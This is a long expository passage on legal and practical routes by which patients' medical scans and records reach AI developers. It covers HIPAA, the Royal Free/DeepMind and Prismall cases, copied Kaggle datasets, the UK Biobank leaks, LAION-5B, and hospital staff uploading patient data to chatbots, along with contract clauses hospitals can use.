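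A limited data set is still protected health information, so the ban on sales applies. For research, the hospital may charge only the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the files. The ban does not cover fully de-identified scans, so the hospital can charge whatever a developer will pay for them. A hospital that wants a share in the finished model should either fully de-identify the scans or get patients' written permission. If it takes a licence in exchange for dated scans, it risks the argument that Pallmeyer found plausible.

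Contractors that handle identifiable records for a hospital, such as companies that store its scans, are "business associates" under HIPAA. They may use the records only as the law and their contract allow, and they need the hospital's permission to de-identify them for their own purposes. A sentence in a storage contract that lets the vendor "create de-identified data" could open the hospital's whole archive to commercial training. Hospitals should look for this sentence in existing contracts as well as new ones.

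Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, which is enforced by the federal health department and state attorneys general. Pallmeyer allowed Dinerstein to argue that the university had broken a contractual promise to comply with HIPAA, but courts in Florida, Kentucky and Ohio have rejected that approach as a way around the law.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The London hospital shared far more revealing data. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK in September 2015. The following month it sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and switched on a live feed of new ones. According to the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), the records included test results, admissions and discharges, and in some cases names, addresses and clinicians' notes. They also included radiology reports,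 so DeepMind received text about some patients' scans. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out.

DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams tracked creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and applied fixed NHS rules, without AI. According to Google's evidence, the developers designed and first tested the app with invented patients. They then loaded all the real records into it for the final safety tests, in which clinicians looked at the data of only 200 to 300 people. This evidence was never tested at trial. Google also said that it had used the records only for Streams, and Prismall's lawyers could not contradict this.

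The agreement also allowed much wider uses of the data, including diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it let Google anonymise the data for research that had ethical approval. In November 2015 an NHS ethics committee approved a DeepMind study that would have used machine learning to predict kidney injury. Google says that the study never went ahead. A memorandum signed in January 2016 named the hospital as an "Anchor Partner" for future projects. The hospital could hardly have told its patients exactly what the data were for, because it had left that open.

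In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says patients were not adequately informed that their data would be used in the test. British clinicians can normally share records for a patient's direct care without asking, because the patient is taken to have agreed. The ICO did not accept that testing an app was direct care. It also found breaches of three other data protection principles, including the one against excessive data, which is understandable if a test on a few hundred patients involved the records of 1.6 million. Google says the ICO misunderstood how the tests worked.

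The hospital did not have to stop using Streams. The ICO asked it to establish a proper legal basis, explain how future trials would respect patients' confidentiality, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, but did not fine it. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that the ICO could have done so, because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospital signed an undertaking, which also committed it to meeting newer data protection law, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). The hospital kept using the app for some years but had stopped by January 2023.

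### Why 1.6 million patients could not sue together

The ICO's finding did not lead to compensation. Prismall, with money from a company that funds lawsuits, first brought a claim under data protection law in 2021, but dropped it in January 2022 after the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Lloyd v Google* had made mass claims of that kind very hard to win. In April 2022, Prismall brought a new claim against Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information, a separate legal wrong.

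English law lets one person sue on behalf of others who have the "same interest". The court could not examine 1.6 million medical histories, so Prismall's lawyers asked only for the minimum that every patient would be owed. The court therefore had to judge the whole claim by the weakest case in the group.

The judge, Heather Williams, imagined that weakest case as a patient who had been to hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and had mentioned the visit on social media, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024). The patient's record did not say what was wrong, and the transfer had not upset them. Such a person could not reasonably expect the information to stay private. Williams threw out the whole claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024, in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024).

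The appeal judges accepted that patients can normally expect identifiable information in their medical notes to be private. A patient whose record contained something sensitive might therefore win an individual claim, though few people would risk the legal costs for what might be a small award. The judges said this kind of case was "always going to be very difficult to bring" as a group claim. The barrister Thomas Evans explains in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2024) that lawyers who narrow a claim until it fits everyone in the group may leave nothing worth suing over.

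A claim over identifiable scans might be slightly stronger, because even a routine mammogram reveals more than a note that someone attended a clinic. But some patients post their own scans online, and a group claim that included them could run into the same difficulty.

### Contract clauses that limit training

Because patients have weak remedies, their protection depends largely on what the hospital writes into its contract. The Chicago and London agreements, and the terms HIPAA requires for a limited data set, suggest five clauses.

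The purpose clause should name the product. Chicago allowed Google to develop "predictive models" in general, and London's wording was broader still. A hospital could instead permit "one model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays" and forbid the developer to use the scans for any other model, including a general one that it later adapts. The hospital will struggle to check compliance, because training takes place on the developer's computers and a finished model does not come with a list of the images used to train it.

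Onward transfer is easier to define. HIPAA requires the recipient of a limited data set to hold its agents to the same restrictions, and I-MED barred its partner from disclosing scans at all. The contract should also say whether companies in the same group count as outsiders. In London, for example, Google UK signed the agreement but DeepMind received the records. A contract binds only those who sign it, however, so if a copy reaches a third party, the hospital can sue its partner but may have no claim against the third party.

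For AI, the most important clause is the one on derived models, which older agreements often lack. It should settle who owns the trained model, whether the developer may sell it or build on it, and what happens to it if the developer breaks the contract. The hospital could require the developer to withdraw and retrain any model that used its scans without permission. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models, so the demand has some precedent. But a developer that has combined scans from 50 hospitals will resist a clause that lets one of them force the product's withdrawal, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist.

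Audit rights let a hospital check what happens to its files, which it otherwise cannot see. HIPAA's terms require recipients to report any misuse they become aware of, which helps with accidents but not with a dishonest partner. A stronger clause would let an independent auditor inspect access logs and the list of datasets used to train each model. Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets and other customers' data, and many hospitals lack the money or expertise to use the right. The Royal Free commissioned its audit only after the ICO asked for one, nearly two years after the records had left the hospital.

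Deletion clauses are common but protect hospitals less than they seem to. The London agreement set an end date of 29 September 2017, when Google was to return the identifiable data and destroy the rest. But Streams was still in use then, and in November 2019 the hospital was still instructing DeepMind to delete old records. A hospital can ask for a signed certificate of deletion, but it can't search the developer's backups. Because deleting the data does not undo training, the deletion clause needs to refer to the clause on derived models.

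All five clauses need a remedy that works in practice. A hospital that sues over misused scans may struggle, as Dinerstein did, to prove what it lost, especially if it gave the scans away for research. The contract can avoid some of this difficulty by fixing the damages in advance, provided the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment. It can also give the hospital the right to seek a court order that stops the training. Even then, the hospital has to be willing to sue a partner whose software its own doctors may be using.

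## Public image collections that were copied and scraped

The hospitals in Chicago and London knew who held their records, but a hospital that adds scans to a public collection soon loses track of them, because anyone who downloads the files can post them elsewhere. These copies often lack the original licence, so a developer may train a commercial model on them without knowing that the licence forbids this, or that there is one.

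### How one archive became 640 datasets

PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-CXR, is less well known among AI developers than Kaggle, a Google-owned site that runs machine-learning competitions, and Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Kaggle and Hugging Face both let ordinary users upload datasets. To study what happens to medical images on these two sites, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues took the ten most-cited datasets in each of three fields (ordinary pictures, text and medical imaging) and recorded where each dataset's creators host it, its licence and which other sites carry it.

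Fewer than half of the ten medical datasets had a licence. A listed licence can also be wrong. A popular dataset index showed DRIVE, a set of retinal photographs, under a licence that allows commercial use, but DRIVE's creators told the researchers that they had never specified a licence.

The team then traced copies of the ISIC archive, a collection of skin-lesion photographs that developers use to train melanoma detectors. The archive's own competition datasets, from 2016 to 2020, take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024 Kaggle held 640 ISIC-related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Hugging Face had another 27 datasets. Some of these were useful new versions, with cropped pictures or an outline drawn around each lesion. But several popular ones, with about 13,000 downloads each, gave no source or licence. This matters to companies because some ISIC images are free for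 any use and others cannot be used commercially.

Kaggle also had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a set of brain-tumour scans, and 24 copies of the INbreast mammograms, one of which its uploader described as "a backup". A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because a heart collection and a lung collection are both abbreviated ACDC. The team found a copy of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation on Hugging Face.

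Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, but the team found datasets with a perfect score whose stated origin was as vague as "uses internet sources". A high score mostly means that the uploader filled in the form, and does not show that they had the right to share the images.

Careless copying also makes models worse. Many copies keep only the pictures and the diagnoses, and without patient numbers a developer can't tell whether scans of the same person are in both the training set and the test set. If they are, the model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

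The 2024 counts cover only well-known collections on two sites, and they do not show how many copies broke a licence or ended up in a commercial product. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues think companies making clinical AI are unlikely to rely only on open datasets, since they can buy better-documented scans. Copies of public collections are therefore probably a bigger problem with small start-ups, and with general-purpose models whose developers collect whatever data they can find.

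The team suggests that these sites appoint data administrators, who would check licences and documentation when a dataset arrives, and data stewards, who would monitor it afterwards. PhysioNet's editors already vet each submission. Doing this on a site the size of Kaggle would cost much more, and the team warns against leaving the work to unpaid volunteers.

### Licences that are missing or contradictory

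The original publishers are often careless as well. Researchers regularly run competitions in which teams train models on a shared set of scans, which other developers then reuse for years. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) audited 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, which set 458 tasks. Thirty observers recorded the details of each task from websites, papers and design documents.

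Of the 398 tasks with a standard licence or terms clear enough to interpret, 80% had some problem with licensing or access. Many of these problems were minor, such as having to register before downloading. More seriously, the team could find no licence for 16%, and 20% had different licences in different places, such as the competition's website and the published paper. In all, the team classed 38% as potentially non-compliant with the law or the licence's own conditions. It relied on public documents and did not legally review each case, so the figure is an estimate of how many tasks need a lawyer's attention.

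The owner of a dataset without a licence legally keeps all rights by default, but some developers treat such datasets as free to use. A missing licence also weakens the position of the hospital that supplied the scans, because it is hard to accuse a developer of breaking unwritten terms. If a dataset's website and paper give different licences, a developer can point to the more generous one.

Even a clear licence may not settle whether AI training is allowed. In 18% of tasks the licence banned "derivatives", meaning altered versions of the work, and Reinke and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a trained model counts as one. Other licences require users to credit the source, or to release anything they build from the data on the same terms. A developer who trains one model on several datasets with incompatible terms can hardly satisfy all of them.

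Companies use competition data. MammoScreen, a mammogram reader that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, grew out of a competition. Yet the organisers of 40% of tasks did not report how they had de-identified the images, and 35% of the tasks for which ethics approval was relevant lacked information about it. Reinke and colleagues attribute these gaps more to a lack of legal help than to negligence.

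### What the MIMIC-CXR terms can do about strangers

The terms for MIMIC-CXR are much clearer. PhysioNet's agreement forbids users from sharing the images or identifying anyone, and requires them to keep the files secure and use them only for lawful scientific research. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

Whoever uploaded the copy to Hugging Face had therefore probably broken the agreement or received the images from someone who had. If PhysioNet can identify the person responsible, it can withdraw their access and could sue for breach of contract. But people who download the copy from Hugging Face have not accepted the agreement, and they cannot learn about it from an undocumented copy.

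PhysioNet or the Boston hospital would need some other legal claim against these strangers, and the options are poor. They could argue that a company induced the original user to break the contract, but that requires evidence of intent, which was also missing in the Chicago case. A copyright claim is uncertain. The US Copyright Office says it will not register images that X-ray, ultrasound or MRI machines produce, because the law protects human creative work. The claim may be stronger for the radiologists' reports, which a person wrote.

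Privacy law does not help much either. HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, not to a stranger who finds files online. After the EU court's 2025 ruling, the GDPR may not apply to a company that cannot realistically identify the patients.

The agreement still has some value against third parties. Once PhysioNet has written to a company to explain the terms, the company can no longer say that it did not know about them, which makes a later claim easier. But PhysioNet first has to learn that the company has used the images. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, so the hospital may need a statistical test of the finished model to find out. The agreement also deters the people who sign it from breaking it, since many of them depend on access to such data for their careers.

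### How to get a copy removed

The quickest remedy is often to ask the website to remove the copy. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a case from July 2026. The dataset, "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", was supposed to show people who had had a stroke, but it contained photographs of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, and of celebrities. Researchers had trained stroke detectors on it.

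Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician at Queensland University of Technology, first complained to Kaggle that the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up. Barnett then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several appeared to show a child, and the paper's authors had obtained the child's consent for publication in that journal. The journal requires written permission for reuse. Barnett told the journal, the journal complained to Kaggle about the copyright violation, and Kaggle removed the dataset.

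Many takedowns in the United States follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The owner sends the website a notice that identifies the copied work and its location. The website avoids liability for the uploader's copying if it removes the material promptly. The uploader can object, and the website may then restore the material unless the owner sues.

Copyright notices suit journals that own photographs, but they are less suitable for hospitals with X-rays, which the hospital may not hold copyright in. They are also of little use to patients. The child's family probably could not have sent one, because the rights normally belong to the photographer or publisher. Kaggle also has rules against other kinds of violation, but Barnett's experience suggests that copyright complaints get faster results.

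Taking a dataset down does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Kaggle notifies the uploader, who can appeal, but visitors to the old page see only an error message. Retraction Watch asked Kaggle how it tells users that a dataset has been removed, but the company did not address the question. The journal *Scientific Reports* has retracted a paper that used the images, but at least two more papers using them appeared in 2026. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to see how common such problems are.

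### UK Biobank: data that was never public

UK Biobank holds health records, genetic data and other information from 500,000 British volunteers, and scans of some of them. Researchers must apply for access with a specific project, and their institutions must sign a contract that forbids passing the data on. Despite these restrictions, the data appeared in public in 2026.

Some UK Biobank data leaked by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish their computer code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with the code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a *Guardian* investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such leaks. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. A reporter found the records of a volunteer, who had agreed to the test,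 using their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that there was no evidence that any participant had been "unwillingly identified". That can be true, because the volunteer was willing, but the test shows that an unwilling person's records could be found in the same way.

UK Biobank has also relied on takedown notices. By late April 2026, a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl had counted 110 notices against 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*). According to UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, its software now searches GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites every day. A quick scan looks for patterns such as participants' ID numbers, including in old versions of files.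 An AI system then examines suspicious repositories, including any image files, and judges whether they expose real participants. If they do, the researcher responsible removes the data or UK Biobank sends a legal notice. Hospitals that share scans could copy this approach, although few could afford it alone.

The other leak was deliberate. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to the Oversight Committee findings that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most offered analysis help or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

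The records in these listings were tables rather than scans, but the case matters for imaging because it shows how people who never signed an access agreement can obtain restricted data. According to the hospitals concerned, a postgraduate student exported one set of records using a colleague's login, and a temporary employee exported another through a registered researcher's account. Neither the student nor the employee was registered on the project. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals reported.

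Since 2024 UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its own online platform and had blocked direct downloads of participants' data. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the sellers used this gap by modifying the data before they exported it. It closed the platform on 23 April and said it would not reopen it until it had a system for checking exported files. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for a meeting on 16 December 2026, mentions a staged reopening but gives no dates.

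Older downloads are harder to control. Before the rules changed, about 1,500 institutions had permission to keep copies of the data on their own computers. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs. UK Biobank had created exemptions after imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked tools for analysing images, so scans are probably among the data still held elsewhere.

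UK Biobank banned the institutions involved, which also affects their other researchers and gives each institution a reason to supervise its staff. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, began looking into whether a third party had committed a crime under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The offence also applies to people who have not signed a data use agreement. But it covers only personal data, and a foreign suspect would be difficult to prosecute.

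By 22 May, only 158 of about 425,000 people whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The committee found that participants were most upset that they learned of the incident from the news before UK Biobank wrote to them. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute raised a more fundamental complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, pointing out that between 2006 and 2021 participants were assured that only anonymised data would be shared.

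Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that checking researchers before they get access is not enough, and that oversight should continue for as long as anyone holds the data. This seems right, but continued oversight is much easier for a biobank that keeps the data on its own platform than for a hospital whose images are already on Kaggle.

### A patient's photographs in LAION-5B

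Some medical pictures reach AI developers without having been part of a research collection. In 2022 a Californian artist who uses the name Lapine found two photographs of herself in LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned images gathered from the web. A surgeon had taken them nearly a decade earlier, after operations connected with dyskeratosis congenita, a genetic disorder that affects the bone marrow. Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* reports that Lapine had signed a form that allowed the photographs to be used only in her medical record.

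Nobody knows how the pictures got onto the web, and the surgeon died in 2018. The news site Ars Technica confirmed that the pictures were in the dataset and found thousands of similar patient photographs there. Some of these patients may have agreed to publication, for instance in a journal, so the number whose pictures were misused is unknown.

LAION, the German non-profit organisation that made the dataset, publishes a list of image addresses and captions but does not distribute the images. It took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with the captions that the pages' authors had written. LAION's software then downloaded each image, used an AI model to check how well it matched its caption, and discarded the poor matches.

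A developer turns the list into training data by running a program that visits every address, downloads the picture and saves it with its caption. A model that generates images can then learn to connect words with pictures. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, used part of LAION-5B in this way. It is not known whether Lapine's photographs were in that part.

When Lapine asked for help on LAION's online forum, a LAION engineer suggested getting the pictures removed from the website that hosted them. This was reasonable advice, though it couldn't remove copies already downloaded. Once a website deletes a picture, the link in LAION's dataset stops working, so nobody can download the picture from that site again. In this respect, a dataset of links is better for patients than one of copied files, which nobody can recall.

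But the advice leaves the patient to find the website and persuade its owner to remove the picture, which may also appear at other addresses. If LAION deletes the link instead, people who already have the old list can still use it. Neither step removes the picture from the computers of developers who have downloaded it. Nor does either step change a model that has already learned from the picture, because the model does not look up the list when someone uses it. Only retraining without the picture would be sure to remove its effect. That effect is probably tiny for one picture among billions, but no developer is likely to pay for retraining at one patient's request.

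Hospitals can do more to prevent such cases than to correct them. A signed consent form does not protect photographs stored on an unprotected web server. Some researchers propose altering images before release so that models learn little from them, but hospitals are unlikely to have done this to photographs that were meant to stay in a medical file.

### LAION since 2022

LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, and encouraged people with the old version to replace it. The clean-up relied on lists from child-protection organisations, so it would not have identified an adult patient's clinical photographs.

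Two German courts have ruled for LAION on copyright. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency's website to compare it with its caption. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that LAION could do this under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, for scientific research. The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It also found that the general exception for data mining applied, because the agency had not stated its objection in a form that software could read. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

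These rulings cover the making of the dataset, not whether a company may train a commercial model on it. Given the second ruling, a hospital that wants to keep its website's pictures out of such datasets should still state its objection in machine-readable form, for example in the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.

The rulings also do not address patients' privacy. Copyright in a clinical photograph usually belongs to the photographer or the clinic, so a patient in Lapine's position would have to rely on data protection law. The GDPR gives health data extra protection. It relaxes that protection for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a photograph leaked from a surgeon's files would not qualify. A European patient who could be identified from such a photograph would therefore have a stronger case against a dataset's maker than Kneschke had, though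 winning would not remove the picture from any model.

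## Weill Cornell: staff who put patient data into AI tools

Nobody knows how Lapine's photographs got from a surgeon's files onto the web, but staff at several American hospitals are known to have put patient data into AI tools in 2026. The case closest to imaging happened at Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical school whose doctors also treat patients.

### What happened in New York

On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell published a notice about a breach in its radiology research. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that unnamed people had entered information from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and an affiliated imaging service into AI tools to process it with machine learning. They did this without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The Taiwanese news report *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*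 (葉, 2026) adds that they were employees and entered the data between 10 and 20 June.

The data included medical record numbers, accession numbers, examination dates and times, and the names of facilities and clinicians. They also included clinical details such as diagnoses, treatment plans, past procedures and medication. According to Stempniak, the staff did not enter patients' names, postal or email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers or financial information.

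An accession number is the number a radiology department gives to each examination. Outsiders can do little with it, but anyone with access to the hospital's archive can use it to look up the scan and the patient's name. The data were therefore pseudonymised at best, and HIPAA still covered them.

Neither account of the notice mentions anyone uploading images or training a model. "Machine learning" could mean that researchers asked a chatbot to sort radiology reports by diagnosis, which would not in itself have trained the chatbot. They may instead have used the records to train their own model, or the tools' providers may have kept the data and trained on them later. The public facts show an unauthorised disclosure, but not whether it led to unauthorised training.

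Weill Cornell learned of the problem on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last entry. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It found no sign that unauthorised people had seen the data or that anyone had misused them. HIPAA gives hospitals up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients, and the notice appeared on the sixtieth day.

### How common this is

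An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The upload affected 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). According to 星島日報's *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (2026), these patients were admitted between May and September 2026, and the spreadsheet included their names, admission dates, record numbers and prescriptions. The hospital discovered the problem on 21 September and began writing to patients on 22 October.

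The employee deleted the prompts and files from the tool's history, and the hospital asked the company to erase its copy. The hospital also offered patients a year of free credit monitoring. This is a standard response to data theft, but it does little here because the file contained no Social Security or financial account numbers, and credit monitoring can't detect whether a model has learned from a prescription list.

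The other cases were smaller. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, reported that someone working on a study approved by its ethics board had accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May. The file may have contained record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic information. 葉 reports that an employee of a psychiatric facility in Washington State repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The state government wrote to 12 affected families. A similar incident at a state psychiatric hospital affected four patients.

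These are only the cases that someone noticed and reported. Press reports often say that 40% of hospital staff have seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and that 20% have used one themselves. 葉 credits these figures to *The HIPAA Journal*, but they match a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells information and software to hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, the survey reached 518 American health professionals in December 2025, and 17% had used an unapproved tool (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). The 57% in the headline is the sum of 40% and 17%, which is correct only if nobody is in both groups.

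One in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care. The survey does not show how many entered patient data, because a doctor can ask a chatbot about drug doses without mentioning a patient. Wolters Kluwer also sells AI tools to hospitals and benefits if they worry about unapproved ones. The figures are good evidence that the use of unapproved tools is common, but a poor basis for estimating how many records have leaked.

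### When an upload becomes training data

When someone uploads a scan to a chatbot, the file goes to the provider's servers, where the model processes it to produce an answer. This does not change the model. The provider then usually stores the conversation so the user can return to it. If its terms and the user's settings allow, it may later select stored conversations, remove some personal details, have employees or contractors review a sample, and use the material to train a new model.

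Deleting the file works only before that last step, and users cannot see when it happens. How much an upload matters therefore depends on the type of account. The table shows the main rules of three large providers at the end of 2025. The companies revise them often, so a hospital should check the current versions.

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts and programming interface (API) | Storage and deletion |
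|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | May train on chats unless the user switches this off | No training unless the customer agrees | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions; normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | No training by default | Keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise applies a 30-day period |
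| Google (Gemini) | May train on chats while the user's activity setting is on | No training on business accounts or the paid API without permission; may use data sent to the free API | Deletes saved chats after 18 months by default; keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |

An API lets other software send requests directly to a model, and researchers often use one to process many files at once. A student who sends a thousand scans through a free API may be giving them to the provider for training, though people tend to assume that APIs are always safe.

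Under OpenAI's terms, if the user of a personal account rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may still be used for training, even if the user has switched training off. Courts can also require providers to keep chats that they would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to do so because the chats were possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. That requirement ended in September.

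Rules on training also do not determine whether the upload was lawful. A hospital that sends identifiable records to an outside company without the contract HIPAA requires violates HIPAA even if the company never trains on them. A doctor who crops the name off an X-ray and uploads it to a personal account may add the image to a commercial training set without revealing the patient's identity.

### Patients who upload their own scans

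Patients have a legal right to copies of their scans, and many now upload them to chatbots. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes a dedicated area of ChatGPT for health records. When OpenAI first announced the feature in January 2026, it said it would not train its main models on conversations there. If a patient uploads an MRI scan to an ordinary chat instead, only ChatGPT's usual terms apply.

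HIPAA usually stops applying once patients hand their own records to a technology company. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), law professor Glenn Cohen warns that sharing records with AI can expose people to new risks. The company must still keep its promises, and US consumer regulators can act if it breaks them. In Europe the gap is smaller because the GDPR also covers technology companies that hold health data.

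Calling AI training on scans that patients upload "unauthorised" would be odd if the patients accepted the terms, although few people read them. Hospitals are not responsible for what patients do with their copies. A ban would be impossible, and it would also be unkind, since some patients upload a scan because nobody has explained it to them. Jordan Dale, who oversees health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, encourages patients to use ChatGPT Health but wants to see the conversation, according to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). Hospitals could put a short note beside the download button telling patients to crop out their name and check the training setting before uploading a scan.

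### Vendors that improve their products

Hospitals approve some of the software that receives patient data. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) describes a federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital uses Abridge, a tool that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A parent of two children treated there alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not get proper consent. The parent also claims not to have known the tool was in use.

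The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The case concerns audio, not images, but it is relevant to radiology because suppliers of imaging software can learn from a hospital's data in the same way.

Suppose a hospital rents a program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. Whenever a radiologist rejects a mark, the supplier may receive the scan and the correction, which together make the kind of labelled example that developers otherwise pay for. The contract may let the supplier use customer data "to provide, maintain and improve" its services. The hospital's lawyers may take "improve" to mean fixing faults in the hospital's installation, while the supplier takes it to mean training the next version for all its customers.

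Whelan (2026), in *Protected health information and the AI gold rush putting it at risk*, argues that HIPAA and the contracts it requires do not permit unrestricted reuse of patient data for AI training. A hospital can cite this argument to a supplier that claims otherwise, but they could still disagree about which uses count as part of the service, and about data that the supplier has de-identified with the hospital's permission. The hospital should therefore define "improve" in the contract, say who may use its radiologists' corrections, and refuse any term that lets the supplier change the data rules by updating a web page.

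### A hospital that approved the upload first

Researchers can send scans to a commercial model without hiding it from their institution. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* (Maruyama, Toyama et al., 2026) reports a test of six OpenAI models at Tohoku University Hospital in Japan, using PET scans of 120 patients with oesophageal cancer. The models had to judge whether the cancer had spread from these scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar.

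The hospital's ethics board explicitly approved the transfer of de-identified images to the company's servers. The researchers removed all the DICOM metadata, converted each scan to a JPEG, and cropped it to the area between the neck and the pelvis. They cropped the scans to remove normal hot spots in the mouth and bladder, which also removed the face. They stored the list linking study numbers to patients separately, with restricted access.

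The board waived individual consent, and the hospital announced the study on its website so that patients could opt out. This is weak protection, since people treated between 2019 and 2021 had little reason to check the site years later. The paper also mentions that the features used are available in ChatGPT Plus, a paid personal plan. The researchers used the API, but a team that repeated the study on a Plus account would be under different rules on AI training.

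The models were less accurate than the physicians, with correct answers in 34% to 78% of cases across the tasks, against 60% to 85%. The study is a good example of the review that staff elsewhere skipped, because someone asked in advance which images would go to which company, and a board could have refused. Loma Linda's study also had ethics approval, but the upload there was a mistake, and approval does not stop a researcher from choosing the wrong file.

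### What hospitals can do

A ban alone is unlikely to work. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, half of the respondents gave faster work as a reason for using unapproved tools, and a ban does not reduce their workload. Hospitals probably do better if they offer an approved tool that is equally quick. URMC's *HIPAA Highlights* (2026), a staff bulletin from a medical centre in Rochester, New York, names one AI tool that employees must use for any patient data, which is an easy rule to remember.

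Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises health providers to confirm that a signed privacy contract covers the specific version of the product they use. Staff may assume that the hospital's agreement with a company also covers the free app on their phones. The contract for an approved tool should also expressly forbid training on prompts, uploaded files and corrections, and set a short storage period. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) recommends that hospitals consider keeping an inventory of their AI tools, which would also help them find agreements that predate any such clause.

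Blocking an AI tool is faster but cruder. Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, after finding that a physician had used it with information from more than 100 patient records. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that the chief information officer faced objections, and that other hospitals have built such tools into their record systems instead. More than 950,000 American clinicians had used OpenEvidence by June 2026, so many of those affected by a block will already have used it. A network block also does not stop someone from photographing a screen with a phone, and the photograph may include the patient's name at the edge of the scan.

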